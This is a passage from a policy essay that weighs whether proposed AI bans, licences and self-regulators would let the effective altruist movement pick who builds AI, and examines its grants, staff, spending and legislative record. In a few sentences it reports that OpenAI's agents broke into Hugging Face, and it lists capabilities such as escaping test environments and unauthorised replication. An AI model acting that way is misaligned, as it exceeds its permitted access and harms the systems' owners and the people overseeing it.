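ControlAI later folded the idea into a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, which has three phases, beginning with Safety. The shared project, GUARD, comes after the initial restrictions. In an emergency, a developer or a supplier of computing power would have to shut a model down. A reader of the plan on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, thought companies might hesitate because of the cost. The reader suggested giving the off switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the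 regulator used it needlessly. The MAGIC paper doesn't offer even this small remedy.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists "internal power grabs" among the risks a central project must guard against. It proposes that a board approve limits on the authority of the AI systems that help with research. This could help, but whoever appoints the board could influence those limits.

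Premises 1 and 2 are true of this design almost by definition. MAGIC is also better evidence than anything The Dossier cites for its suspicion that campaigners want a few approved builders. But MAGIC does not fit the accusation perfectly, because the approved builder would be an international public body, Anthropic's most advanced work would be prohibited along with everyone else's, and the authors offer the design as one of several possible scenarios.

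### A licence

Licensing is the design that gives a new laboratory a real chance, so the preferences of whoever grants the licences matter most under it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a permit system to Congress in April 2024. Its *Model Legislation* (2024), named the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, combines permits with hardware monitoring, emergency powers and changes to civil liability.

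In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section. A new agency would sort AI systems into four levels of concern. It would leave the lowest level alone and require monthly checks for new capabilities at the next. High-concern systems would need a permit and safety measures, and very high-concern systems would need further measures. Officials would decide on permits by making an overall judgement guided by rubrics, rather than by checking fixed requirements, though some applicants could use a fast track. Mowshowitz thought a lot of this needed to be specified better.

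An overall judgement is a very clear instance of premise 2, because two honest officials could read the same application against the same rubrics and disagree. Fixed requirements would reduce that problem, but they go out of date, and a laboratory could meet all of them with a model that was dangerous in some new way.

The fiercest criticism of the bill is Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, from a libertarian magazine. Words like "dictatorial" aside, its complaints are about particular clauses:

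- The president appoints an administrator, who can attach conditions to a permit and halt the research if a permitted model turns out to be too capable.
- The administrator can shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months without anyone else's approval.
- If the president declares an emergency, the administrator can seize or destroy hardware and software, and guards can clear people out of buildings.
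- The administrator can update the rules, but a ratchet makes it hard to loosen them.
- The bill tries to narrow the courts' standard of review, shortens the time for appeals and exempts the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules.

The new laboratory's permit would probably depend on a different clause. According to Reason, open-source projects would have to verify and track the identity of every user and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest" in the software. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can at least try to do this, but a laboratory that publishes weights can't, because anyone who downloads a copy can pass it on. The administrator could refuse the permit for that reason, without knowing or considering who the laboratory's allies were.

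A licensing rule can therefore determine who builds AI without naming any developer. Whoever drafted the clause on open source would have done more to exclude this laboratory than the official who signed the refusal. Critics who look only for effective altruists inside the regulator could miss the more important stage, when the criteria are written. But drafters have limited influence too. The Center for AI Policy invited congressional offices to use all or part of its draft bill, which had no sponsor in Congress when Reason wrote about it.

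Some of Reason's other complaints are weaker than it thinks. The president appoints the heads of many agencies, and a president who distrusted effective altruism would be unlikely to pick an administrator from the movement. The ratchet would make permits harder for everyone to get, which favours stopping AI but not any particular developer, although rules that are expensive for everyone may still favour the richest companies. Reason also objects that the agency would be funded by its own fees and fines, which would give it a motive to impose them. ControlAI, in a brief for American policymakers that also calls for licensing, treats funding from fees as an advantage and cites the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines.

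Reason comes closest to premise 3 in a passage about a different bill, California's SB 1047. It predicted that the state's proposed regulator would be "likely staffed with E.A.-influenced AI doomers like those who wrote the bill". That is possible, since regulators hire people who already know the subject, but Reason offers no evidence beyond the bill's sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so the prediction was never tested.

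### Approval by a self-regulator

The newest design lets a laboratory train a model first and answer questions about it afterwards. It is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In April 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published a proposal for an AI equivalent, with compulsory membership and binding rules that the government could approve or modify. Google had adopted the structure by June, according to a later Lawfare article by the same author.

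Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). According to the Bloomberg report, as cited by Fortune (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the SEC would oversee the new body.

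Hassabis wants an industry-funded board of independent technical experts to review models. It would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the tests, the funding and the board's role were all unsettled, so it was unclear how much of this the administration would adopt. President Trump's order against mandatory licensing before release also seems to rule out a veto over new models, unless he changes it.

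Suppose the body did get a veto. The new laboratory would train its model without asking permission, then submit it for review. The reviewers would have to decide whether to judge the model as submitted or as others might modify it once the weights are public. The second test is much harder to pass, but there is a respectable argument for it, since nobody can recall published weights. A board of independent experts would probably have to settle this before it reviewed any open model, and its answer would decide the outcome for every laboratory that planned to publish its weights.

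The laboratory might also be judged by its competitors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that FINRA and its predecessors relied on people in the industry to write rules, inspect firms, investigate violations and expel members, while the SEC reviewed the rules and kept authority over consequential decisions. If the AI body worked the same way, the established companies would help write the standard. Hassabis's independent board is presumably meant to prevent that, but it would then have to look more to universities, government laboratories and non-profits for experts, and some of those non-profits belong to the AI safety community. It seems difficult to find people who understand frontier models and have no connection with either the companies or that community.

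The laboratory would have better options for appeal than under a ban or an authorised project. FINRA has its own equivalent of administrative law judges (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), and the SEC oversees it. An AI body could copy both arrangements. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, the April proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that the industry might capture such a regulator. It argues that companies already shape AI policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process would at least give the government and outsiders a defined role.

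The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, divides the power differently. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), an official would license private verifiers, and every very large frontier developer would have to hire one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to a cabinet secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. The verifier would have no veto, but it could influence the outcome through what it reports, and the official could do so by deciding who may be a verifier. The new laboratory might be exempt if it were too small to count as a very large developer.

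Conservatives have argued both for and against private regulators of this kind. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies, calling them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". A year later, its *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that such a body might be the right fit for AI, because the technology moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. Private rule-makers can move faster, partly because they need to consult fewer people.

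| Design | Who decides | On what standard | Appeal | Result for the new laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for everyone | Nobody, above the line; American and Chinese inspectors, for medium-sized runs; the director-general, for exemptions | A compute limit; approved techniques below it; the director-general's view of what is safe | None for a laboratory, though its government can raise a dispute | Refused, like everyone else |
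| One authorised project | Selectors whom the proposal does not name | Expertise, conflicts of interest, security and nationality | None set out | Shut out, though its staff can apply for jobs |
| Licence | An administrator whom the president appoints | An overall judgement with the help of rubrics | The courts, with narrower review and less time | Could win a permit, but probably not for open weights |
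| Self-regulator | Technical experts, under government supervision | Tests that nobody has yet settled | Probably the supervising agency | Can train, but may not be able to release |

The table doesn't list the laboratory's lack of friends in the AI safety community as a reason for refusal. None of the four designs reserves a place for a movement, and where they specify who makes appointments, it is a president or a pair of governments. Premise 1 holds for all four, at least for exemptions, and premise 2 holds wherever someone has to judge safety. To choose the builders, a movement would have to help write the criteria or supply the people whom governments appoint.

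### Does a full ban avoid the problem?

Supporters of a prohibition reply that nobody can choose the builders if nobody is allowed to build. This works against premise 4 as long as the ban covers everyone, including the state that enforces it, and has no exemptions or built-in path to an approved project. ControlAI's British draft binds the Crown, and the American bill would make the ban on superintelligence permanent. A legislature could still repeal either, but it would have to do so in public.

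Even a ban like that has some effect on who is ahead. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models already trained above their proposed line by mid-2025. Their treaty would let people keep using these models but restrict further training. The new laboratory could never build one to match them. The ban would treat applicants equally from the day it began, but existing companies would keep the models they already had.

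The reply gets weaker if the ban ends when conditions are met, because someone must certify that they have been met. MIRI's conditions for lifting the treaty's restrictions might include years of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence. The decision would formally belong to the American and Chinese governments, since only their council can amend the treaty, but they would have to ask alignment researchers whether the methods worked. A government that wanted to go ahead could look for researchers who said yes. The October 2025 open letter on superintelligence also makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for resuming development, and alignment researchers have no more authority than anyone else to judge whether that condition has been met.

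Exemptions can also let a group choose the builders. MIRI's treaty lets the director-general approve large training runs that he or she considers safe, so a developer that gets an exemption may learn how to build systems that its rivals cannot legally attempt. Parliament or Congress could avoid this by allowing no exemptions, but then safety researchers could not train models they might want to study. A narrower exemption, such as one for named kinds of medical model, would leave less to one official's opinion.

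The most serious difficulty arises when a ban is the first stage of a longer plan. Hausenloy and colleagues expected a few countries to impose national moratoria, which could become the foundation of a treaty and then of MAGIC. They wrote that their aim was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". Scher and colleagues also list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending their ban, and a scenario they sketch ends with the safe implementation of superintelligence. Anyone who supports a ban on these terms is leaving the choice of builders to the people who design the later stage.

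Miotti's name on the 2023 paper is a fair reason to ask him whether the current bills are a disguised bid for MAGIC, though he may have changed his mind since. Neither bill authorises such a project, and supporters would need a further law to create one. A critic who is still worried could ask for a clause that forbids any exempt project unless the legislature votes again. Supporters who sincerely want a universal ban would lose nothing by agreeing to it.

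*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from both the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which differ on who may have the weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a small group of states with nuclear weapons and asks all others not to acquire them, while the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids chemical weapons to all its members. An AI treaty on the nuclear model would favour a small group of states from the start.

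Scher and colleagues respond to people who dislike any concentration of power. They concede that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but they think having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company would then control the first superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, or if several companies build comparable systems at about the same time, the treaty seems to create a risk of abuse with little benefit to offset it.

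A narrower limit would leave the gatekeeper fewer decisions to make. Forethought, a research organisation that has published work by William MacAskill, proposes restricting only the most dangerous capabilities. Under such a rule, the new laboratory could train and publish a large general model as long as it had none of the restricted capabilities. Most developers might never need the gatekeeper's approval.

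The remaining decisions would be harder, though. Somebody would have to write the list of forbidden skills, which might include unauthorised replication, breaking out of a test environment and autonomous self-improvement, as ControlAI's American brief shows. Somebody would then have to decide how much programming skill counts as self-improvement, when every company wants its models to program better. Open weights would again be a problem, because a model released without a forbidden skill might gain it if someone else retrained it. The regulator would have to choose whether to judge the laboratory on what it built or on what others could make of it, unless the statute settled that in advance.

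## How much influence does effective altruism have over AI rules?

Premise 3 holds only if effective altruists shape the judgement of a government-appointed gatekeeper. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, a member of the AI safety community who then worked at OpenAI, called that community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, keeping research secret, and favouring job and grant applicants who worry about AI.

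Every campaign does some of this, but Ngo thinks the AI safety community does it more than most. Its members tend to judge actions by their consequences, and power helps bring about almost any consequence. Many believe the rest of the world will act too late and that somebody needs a central plan. The community also focuses on elites who have much the same motives.

Ngo warned that outsiders resist anyone who seems to be gathering power, however good their reasons. By 2024 critics were attacking companies for withholding models and billionaires for funding so much of the field, and a movement for open-source AI had formed in opposition. He expected bigger fights as more people realised that control over AI mattered, and thought those fights would attract people who were very good at winning them. The campaign against effective altruism in September 2026 fits that prediction.

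His remedies would mean the community accepting less power. He wanted it to work on its legitimacy by informing the public and designing ways to stop anyone from concentrating power. He also thought decision-makers' competence mattered more than whether they already feared AI. In a later addition, he told readers to stop thinking it was their job to *ensure* that AI goes well, because people who think this will try to control anyone who might spoil the plan.

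Ngo went further in the comments under the essay. He wrote that most proposals for AI safety regulation amount to seeking power, because they would make AI safety people "arbitrators of which models are allowed", openly or in effect. This is close to premises 3 and 4, and Ngo shares the community's fears. But he didn't cite a clause that would do this, and MIRI's draft treaty, published a year later, would give the decisions to the US and Chinese governments. A critic could also quote the commenter who told Ngo that success would require something much closer to "'our' people in power". The commenter wanted constraints on how those people used their power, but Ngo still disagreed.

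Several readers objected that Ngo had not mentioned his employer, OpenAI, which they said would benefit if the AI safety community lost influence. He added a disclaimer. One reader compared him to a tobacco company employee who advises anti-smoking campaigners and might be sincere, even right. Ngo's job seems a good reason to check his argument, and his comparison of the community with other movements is the hardest part to check because he had no data. When a commenter asked if the community sought more power than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society, Ngo replied that he had only said "most" advocacy groups.

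Other readers denied that there was a single community. A commenter from Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum, said that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, refused to fund Lightcone, and that he had tried to get the effective altruism community to shut down. Ngo answered that such quarrels look small from outside, as the differences between Protestant churches do to an atheist. He suggested judging how united the factions are by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share. They share some, such as support for safety research and for legislation of some kind, but they are split on limits, as the 2023 debate on a pause and Miotti's rejection of Amodei's slowdown show.

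A later reviewer accepted Ngo's facts but thought the essay had proved irrelevant, because American politics polarises any issue that becomes prominent enough. If so, the community would have been attacked in 2026 no matter how modestly it had behaved, so the attacks are poor evidence that it had grown too powerful.

### Access and control

Ngo describes what the community tries to do, but premise 3 requires it to succeed. Shared funders, old colleagues and subsidised staff show that people from the movement have access to officials, but not that they control decisions. They control a decision only if the official would have decided differently without them. Nobody can rerun a decision to find out, but it helps to know what the official thought beforehand and who else was giving the same advice. The best evidence would be a decision that the movement wanted and everyone else with influence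 opposed.

### Grants and staff in Washington

Politico published the most detailed account of the movement's access in October 2023. Drawing on documents, interviews and staff biographies, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

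Three senators who led on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of the fellows working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI with Josh Hawley. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

The Senate offices that replied to Politico said senators made their own decisions. One fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and another, at the Senate Commerce Committee, had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or choose which offices they joined. Open Philanthropy complicated that denial in a 2022 document, where it said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest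 in global catastrophic risks. It also said there that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

Zwetsloot added that Congress needs fellows because it has few technical experts of its own, and that without expertise it would be at the mercy of corporate lobbyists. This is a fair defence of the programme, but it also suggests that a fellow could have a lot of influence in an office where nobody else understands the subject.

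Politico also listed grants that Open Philanthropy had made to organisations that work on AI policy:

- $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in two grants before its 2019 launch and in 2021
- $15.5 million to the think tank RAND in April and May 2023
- $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety in late 2022
- nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows in 2022

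These figures look reliable. RAND's spokesperson accepted that it had received more than $15 million that year, and CSET confirmed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. A hostile letter to RAND from the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) gives $16 million, citing Open Philanthropy's own grant pages. Politico says that $10 million was for biosecurity research, while the letter describes the whole sum as money for work on AI risk. The letter also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies. Open Philanthropy would not say how much it had spent on fellows beyond the first grant.

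Politico's best evidence for premise 3 is an email. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico describes as a well-known effective altruist, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final. So at least one effective altruist with excellent access to Congress privately asked it to require licences for advanced AI.

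But Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was also publicly urging Congress to license advanced AI. Unlike Alstott, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and another of the movement's contacts, opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

Alstott's boss was Jason Matheny, who worked in the Biden White House before leading RAND. Fox News reported in 2025 that Matheny had told effective altruists in a 2017 speech that there was "low-hanging fruit" in government jobs, that even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence", and that they could also influence agencies by working at think tanks and contractors. A former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had since deliberately placed people who shared his fears. RAND replied that he values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

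Matheny's own words are good evidence that he wanted effective altruists to influence the government. The claim that he succeeded comes from one unnamed person, and Fox doesn't list any appointees or decisions they made. His career does show how closely these organisations are connected, since he was CSET's founding director, sat on Horizon's board and served on the trust that oversees Anthropic.

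Forlini cites the movement's 2024 survey, in which most respondents leaned left. That majority is weak evidence of influence, because people chose whether to answer and most of them don't work on AI policy. If the few who do have similar politics, their access probably depends on who wins elections. It isn't confined to one party, though, since two of the senators with Horizon fellows in 2023 were Republicans.

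### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In October, The Stanford Review alleged that effective altruists had run a campaign exploiting the letter, the attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

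Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and the Stanford Review connects both to effective altruism, sometimes indirectly. For example, Page Hedley of Guidelight used to be a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. But Hedley held that job in 2024 and 2025, after Bankman-Fried's businesses had collapsed in 2022. The Review also cites his colleague Steven Adler's job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and is therefore an unlikely place to recruit people for a slowdown.

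The Stanford Review treats METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, in much the same way. It lists their researchers' past jobs, donors, marriages and former partners. Readers of an independent investigation are entitled to know about the investigators' connections, but those connections don't show that the findings were wrong or that anybody timed their release to help a campaign.

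There is better evidence of coordination in Coxon's case. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including those of Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who warns about superintelligence. Coxon had clearly arranged the interview in advance, and some sympathisers probably knew about the announcement beforehand. People who resign in protest often prepare like this. Coordination around one announcement is weak evidence that anyone planned the July letter or Amodei's September essay as part of the same campaign.

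The supposed campaign also depended on an attack that effective altruists did not stage, as the Stanford Review accepts. The organisers' connections do not explain why 1,300 people at rival companies signed the letter, or why Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. Many signatories may have shared the organisers' fears without belonging to their movement. Messages or draft plans from before July would be much stronger evidence of a campaign, but the article cites none, and it includes no replies from the people it accuses.

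### Political spending on both sides

The movement has rich opponents. By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a loose lobbying campaign in Washington against strict rules for frontier models, alongside Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. In August 2025 some of the industry's investors also entered electoral politics through Leading the Future, a network made up mainly of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The network supports light federal rules that would override stricter state laws.

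Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network's donors and spending, puts total receipts at $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna, together gave $75 million of that. The network claims to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). That figure includes money raised by non-profits, at least one of which does not have to disclose its donors.

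Public First, a rival network, campaigns for stricter rules. Its non-profit arm said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic has donated $40 million, half of it in July, on condition that none goes towards electing candidates (Anthropic, 2026). The Stanford Review describes Public First as "primarily funded by Anthropic", but if the group's total is right, Anthropic's share was at most about two-fifths.

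The two networks spent similar amounts on the midterms. Public First spent over $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Citation Needed records only $37.3 million for Leading the Future, perhaps because it does not count state contests. Safety campaigners no longer face the whole industry's money, because some of it now supports them.

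Neither network could reliably get the results it wanted by spending money. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million to support him and Leading the Future about $8 million to stop him, and he lost. After his defeat, OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Both networks spent little on contested races in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes this to the public's growing dislike of AI.

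By November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina after spending more than $4 million there. Public First helped Manny Rutinel, who championed AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, unseat a Republican incumbent (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Public First also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who went on to lose the general election.

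Even a winning candidate may not do what a donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Critics of effective altruism rarely suggest that Andreessen, one of the group's funders, controls Donalds, and they should be equally careful about suggesting that effective altruists control a senator who has a Horizon fellow in the office.

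The four items on Politico's list of Open Philanthropy's grants total about $120 million over roughly five years. By comparison, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Not all of that was necessarily because of AI. Election money can help decide whether Congress passes a rule at all, while grants support the people who draft it and explain it to officials. If there is a threshold, grants may therefore buy more influence over it.

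Opponents of new rules have another advantage because a federal bill is easier to block than to pass. It has to get through both chambers and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Which rules became law

The table lists the main rules in Britain and the United States since 2023 that people in the AI safety community wrote, advised on or supported.

| Rule | What it would do | What happened |
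|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, 2023 | Make developers of powerful models report their training and safety tests | Took effect; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, 2023 | License advanced AI | Never became law |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill, 2024 | Require permits for the most powerful systems | Never became law |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Impose safety duties and create a state regulator | The governor vetoed it |
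| California's SB 53, 2025 | Make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Became law |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Impose similar duties | Became law, with lower fines than legislators had first passed |
| Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, 2026 | Ban superintelligence | The government refused to support it |
| The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI, then license it | Went to committee |

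The rules that governments have adopted mainly require companies to disclose information. None of the proposed bans or licensing systems has become law, so the movement has not yet helped create a gatekeeper in either country. This counts against premise 3, particularly in Britain. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated the British government's work on regulating advanced AI, but three years later the government rejected a ban that much of the AI safety community wanted.

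The legislative record is an incomplete measure of effective altruism's influence. A movement can lose most of its bills and still shape how legislators think about a subject. Without years of warnings from effective altruists, Congress might not have discussed licences at all in 2023, and the laws that did pass might have been weaker or not passed at all. But many other people, including most of the public, wanted rules on AI by 2025, so it is difficult to credit one movement with the successes.

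### Did the movement change the decision?

The strongest case that effective altruism controls AI rules rests on RAND's part in Biden's executive order. According to Politico's reporting in December 2023, which the Senate letter cites, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. The order also included all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate panel six weeks earlier, according to the letter. RAND told Fox that Matheny had no role in writing the order and that its researchers gave technical advice because policymakers had asked for it.

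The six matching recommendations don't settle whether Alstott persuaded the White House, because he may have recommended things to the Senate that he already knew were in the draft. He and Matheny had both worked in Biden's White House, so they would probably have had access without Open Philanthropy's grants. The administration also had other reasons to want reports on powerful models, because it had already persuaded leading AI companies that summer to promise safety tests.

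Still, RAND's people probably affected which models the order covered and what companies had to report, because officials in a hurry tend to keep competent text that someone else has written. Comparing their drafts with the final order would show how much. If most of the wording survived, premise 3 would be true of section 4, at least in the sense that the movement shaped the rule. Premise 4 would still not follow, because the order gave nobody the power to refuse a developer permission to build. The influence also didn't last, since the next president revoked the order within days of taking office.

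The movement's influence looks much weaker in the case of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. He introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Stanford Review points out that Anthropic ranked second among the contributors to his campaign committee. But Lieu had already called for regulation in 2023, when he said advanced AI had "freaked out" even him. A year later, after months of lobbying from both sides, he said he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on frontier models, and wanted to know what harm a law would prevent.

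The attack on Hugging Face gave Lieu an example, which he cited when he announced the bill. He might well have done the same without Anthropic's donations, but he probably wouldn't have introduced the bill that week without the attack, since warnings alone had not persuaded him in 2024. He may have changed his mind between then and the attack, and two days is very little time to write a bill, so somebody probably had a text ready. If it came from an AI safety group, the group could have influenced what the bill required, even though the attack prompted him to act.

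## Would the movement gain, or the largest AI companies?

David Sacks has given three accounts of who wants AI rules and why. In 2025 he blamed a network of effective altruist billionaires, and that October he accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt start-ups. In November 2026, just after Democrats won Congress, he predicted they would create a federal department to approve frontier models and use it for censorship, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

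One law could serve all three groups, but showing that it serves each one takes separate evidence. A law serves a set of beliefs if officials decide cases as people with those beliefs would. It serves established companies if it raises their profits or keeps competitors out, whatever the officials believe. Premise 3 is about beliefs, so a critic who shows that Anthropic would profit from licensing has a good argument against licensing, but still has to show that effective altruists would choose who builds AI. Anthropic's links to the movement make the two claims easy to confuse.

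### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture means steering a rule or regulator towards a particular group's interests and away from the public's. In his classic 1971 account, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites him in answer to President Trump, who had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives a common American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines for 40 years and never let in a new major carrier.

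AI regulation looks easy to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators have to ask those same companies how it works. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, also sees enormous potential for capture in safety rules. These arguments predict capture but don't document it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly counters them by arguing that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It is more concerned that lawyers, media companies, universities and others whose work AI threatens might press a central regulator to protect them.

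A rule that enriches somebody can also have sincere supporters. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained this in 1983 with the comparison to Baptists and bootleggers that Marc Andreessen uses. Yandle's example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, which closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban and the bootleggers profited from it, without the two groups ever having to meet.

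If the comparison with Baptists and bootleggers fits AI, showing that effective altruists are sincere does not rebut the charge of capture, because the Baptists who supported the ban on Sunday alcohol sales were sincere too. Showing that Anthropic profits would not prove the effective altruists insincere either. The comparison is imperfect because the bootleggers ignored the ban, while a limit on frontier AI would bind the established companies first. Whether those companies would still profit depends on how the rule divides its costs among companies.

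### Who pays?

As an illustration, if a safety rule cost every developer $5 million in tests, audits and paperwork, that would be 25% of a $20 million training budget but only 0.5% of a $1 billion one. The expense might make the small developer give up, but the large one would barely notice it. Townhall makes this argument about audits and contrasts them with liability for harmful products, which costs a company more as its products do more damage.

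Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that under a system like the one for medicines, most of the cost comes from the experiments a company must run before it applies, not from the official decision. They also suggest that approval may work only in an industry with few enough firms for a regulator to watch, although they admit that nobody has proved this. If so, a regulator might be comfortable with a handful of large developers even if none of them lobbied for it.

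An exemption for small developers changes the result. The developer with $20 million now pays nothing, while the one with $1 billion still pays 0.5%. Anthropic proposed such an exemption in June 2026. Its framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The hypothetical $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a company that had just crossed the $500 million threshold.

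The real cost could be far higher. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years for outside evaluation. That is $200 million a year, or 40% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Such a company would presumably need far fewer evaluators than Anthropic, but a rule requiring a similar operation from every company it covered would recreate the original problem for medium-sized companies.

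On 17 October, Sacks warned that an "Anthropic-written" bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would in time cover start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that a fixed number of operations gets cheaper every year. But under the June framework, a start-up would also have to meet the revenue or research-spending test, so his warning holds only if the bill dropped that test. Anthropic also proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year.

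Some rules delay companies instead of costing them money. In November Dario Amodei proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable new model to improve the next one. If this applied only to the leaders, their competitors could catch up while they waited. If it applied to everyone, it would tend to keep the companies in their present order, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning.

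A full ban reverses the incentive because it takes away the product the leading companies hope will be most valuable. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and much of that presumably depends on systems better than today's. Companies could not get permission to build those systems by spending more on compliance. A threshold just above the best current models would help weaker companies, which could keep improving until they reached it. A lower threshold, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would preserve the leaders' head start but stop them from building their next generation of models.

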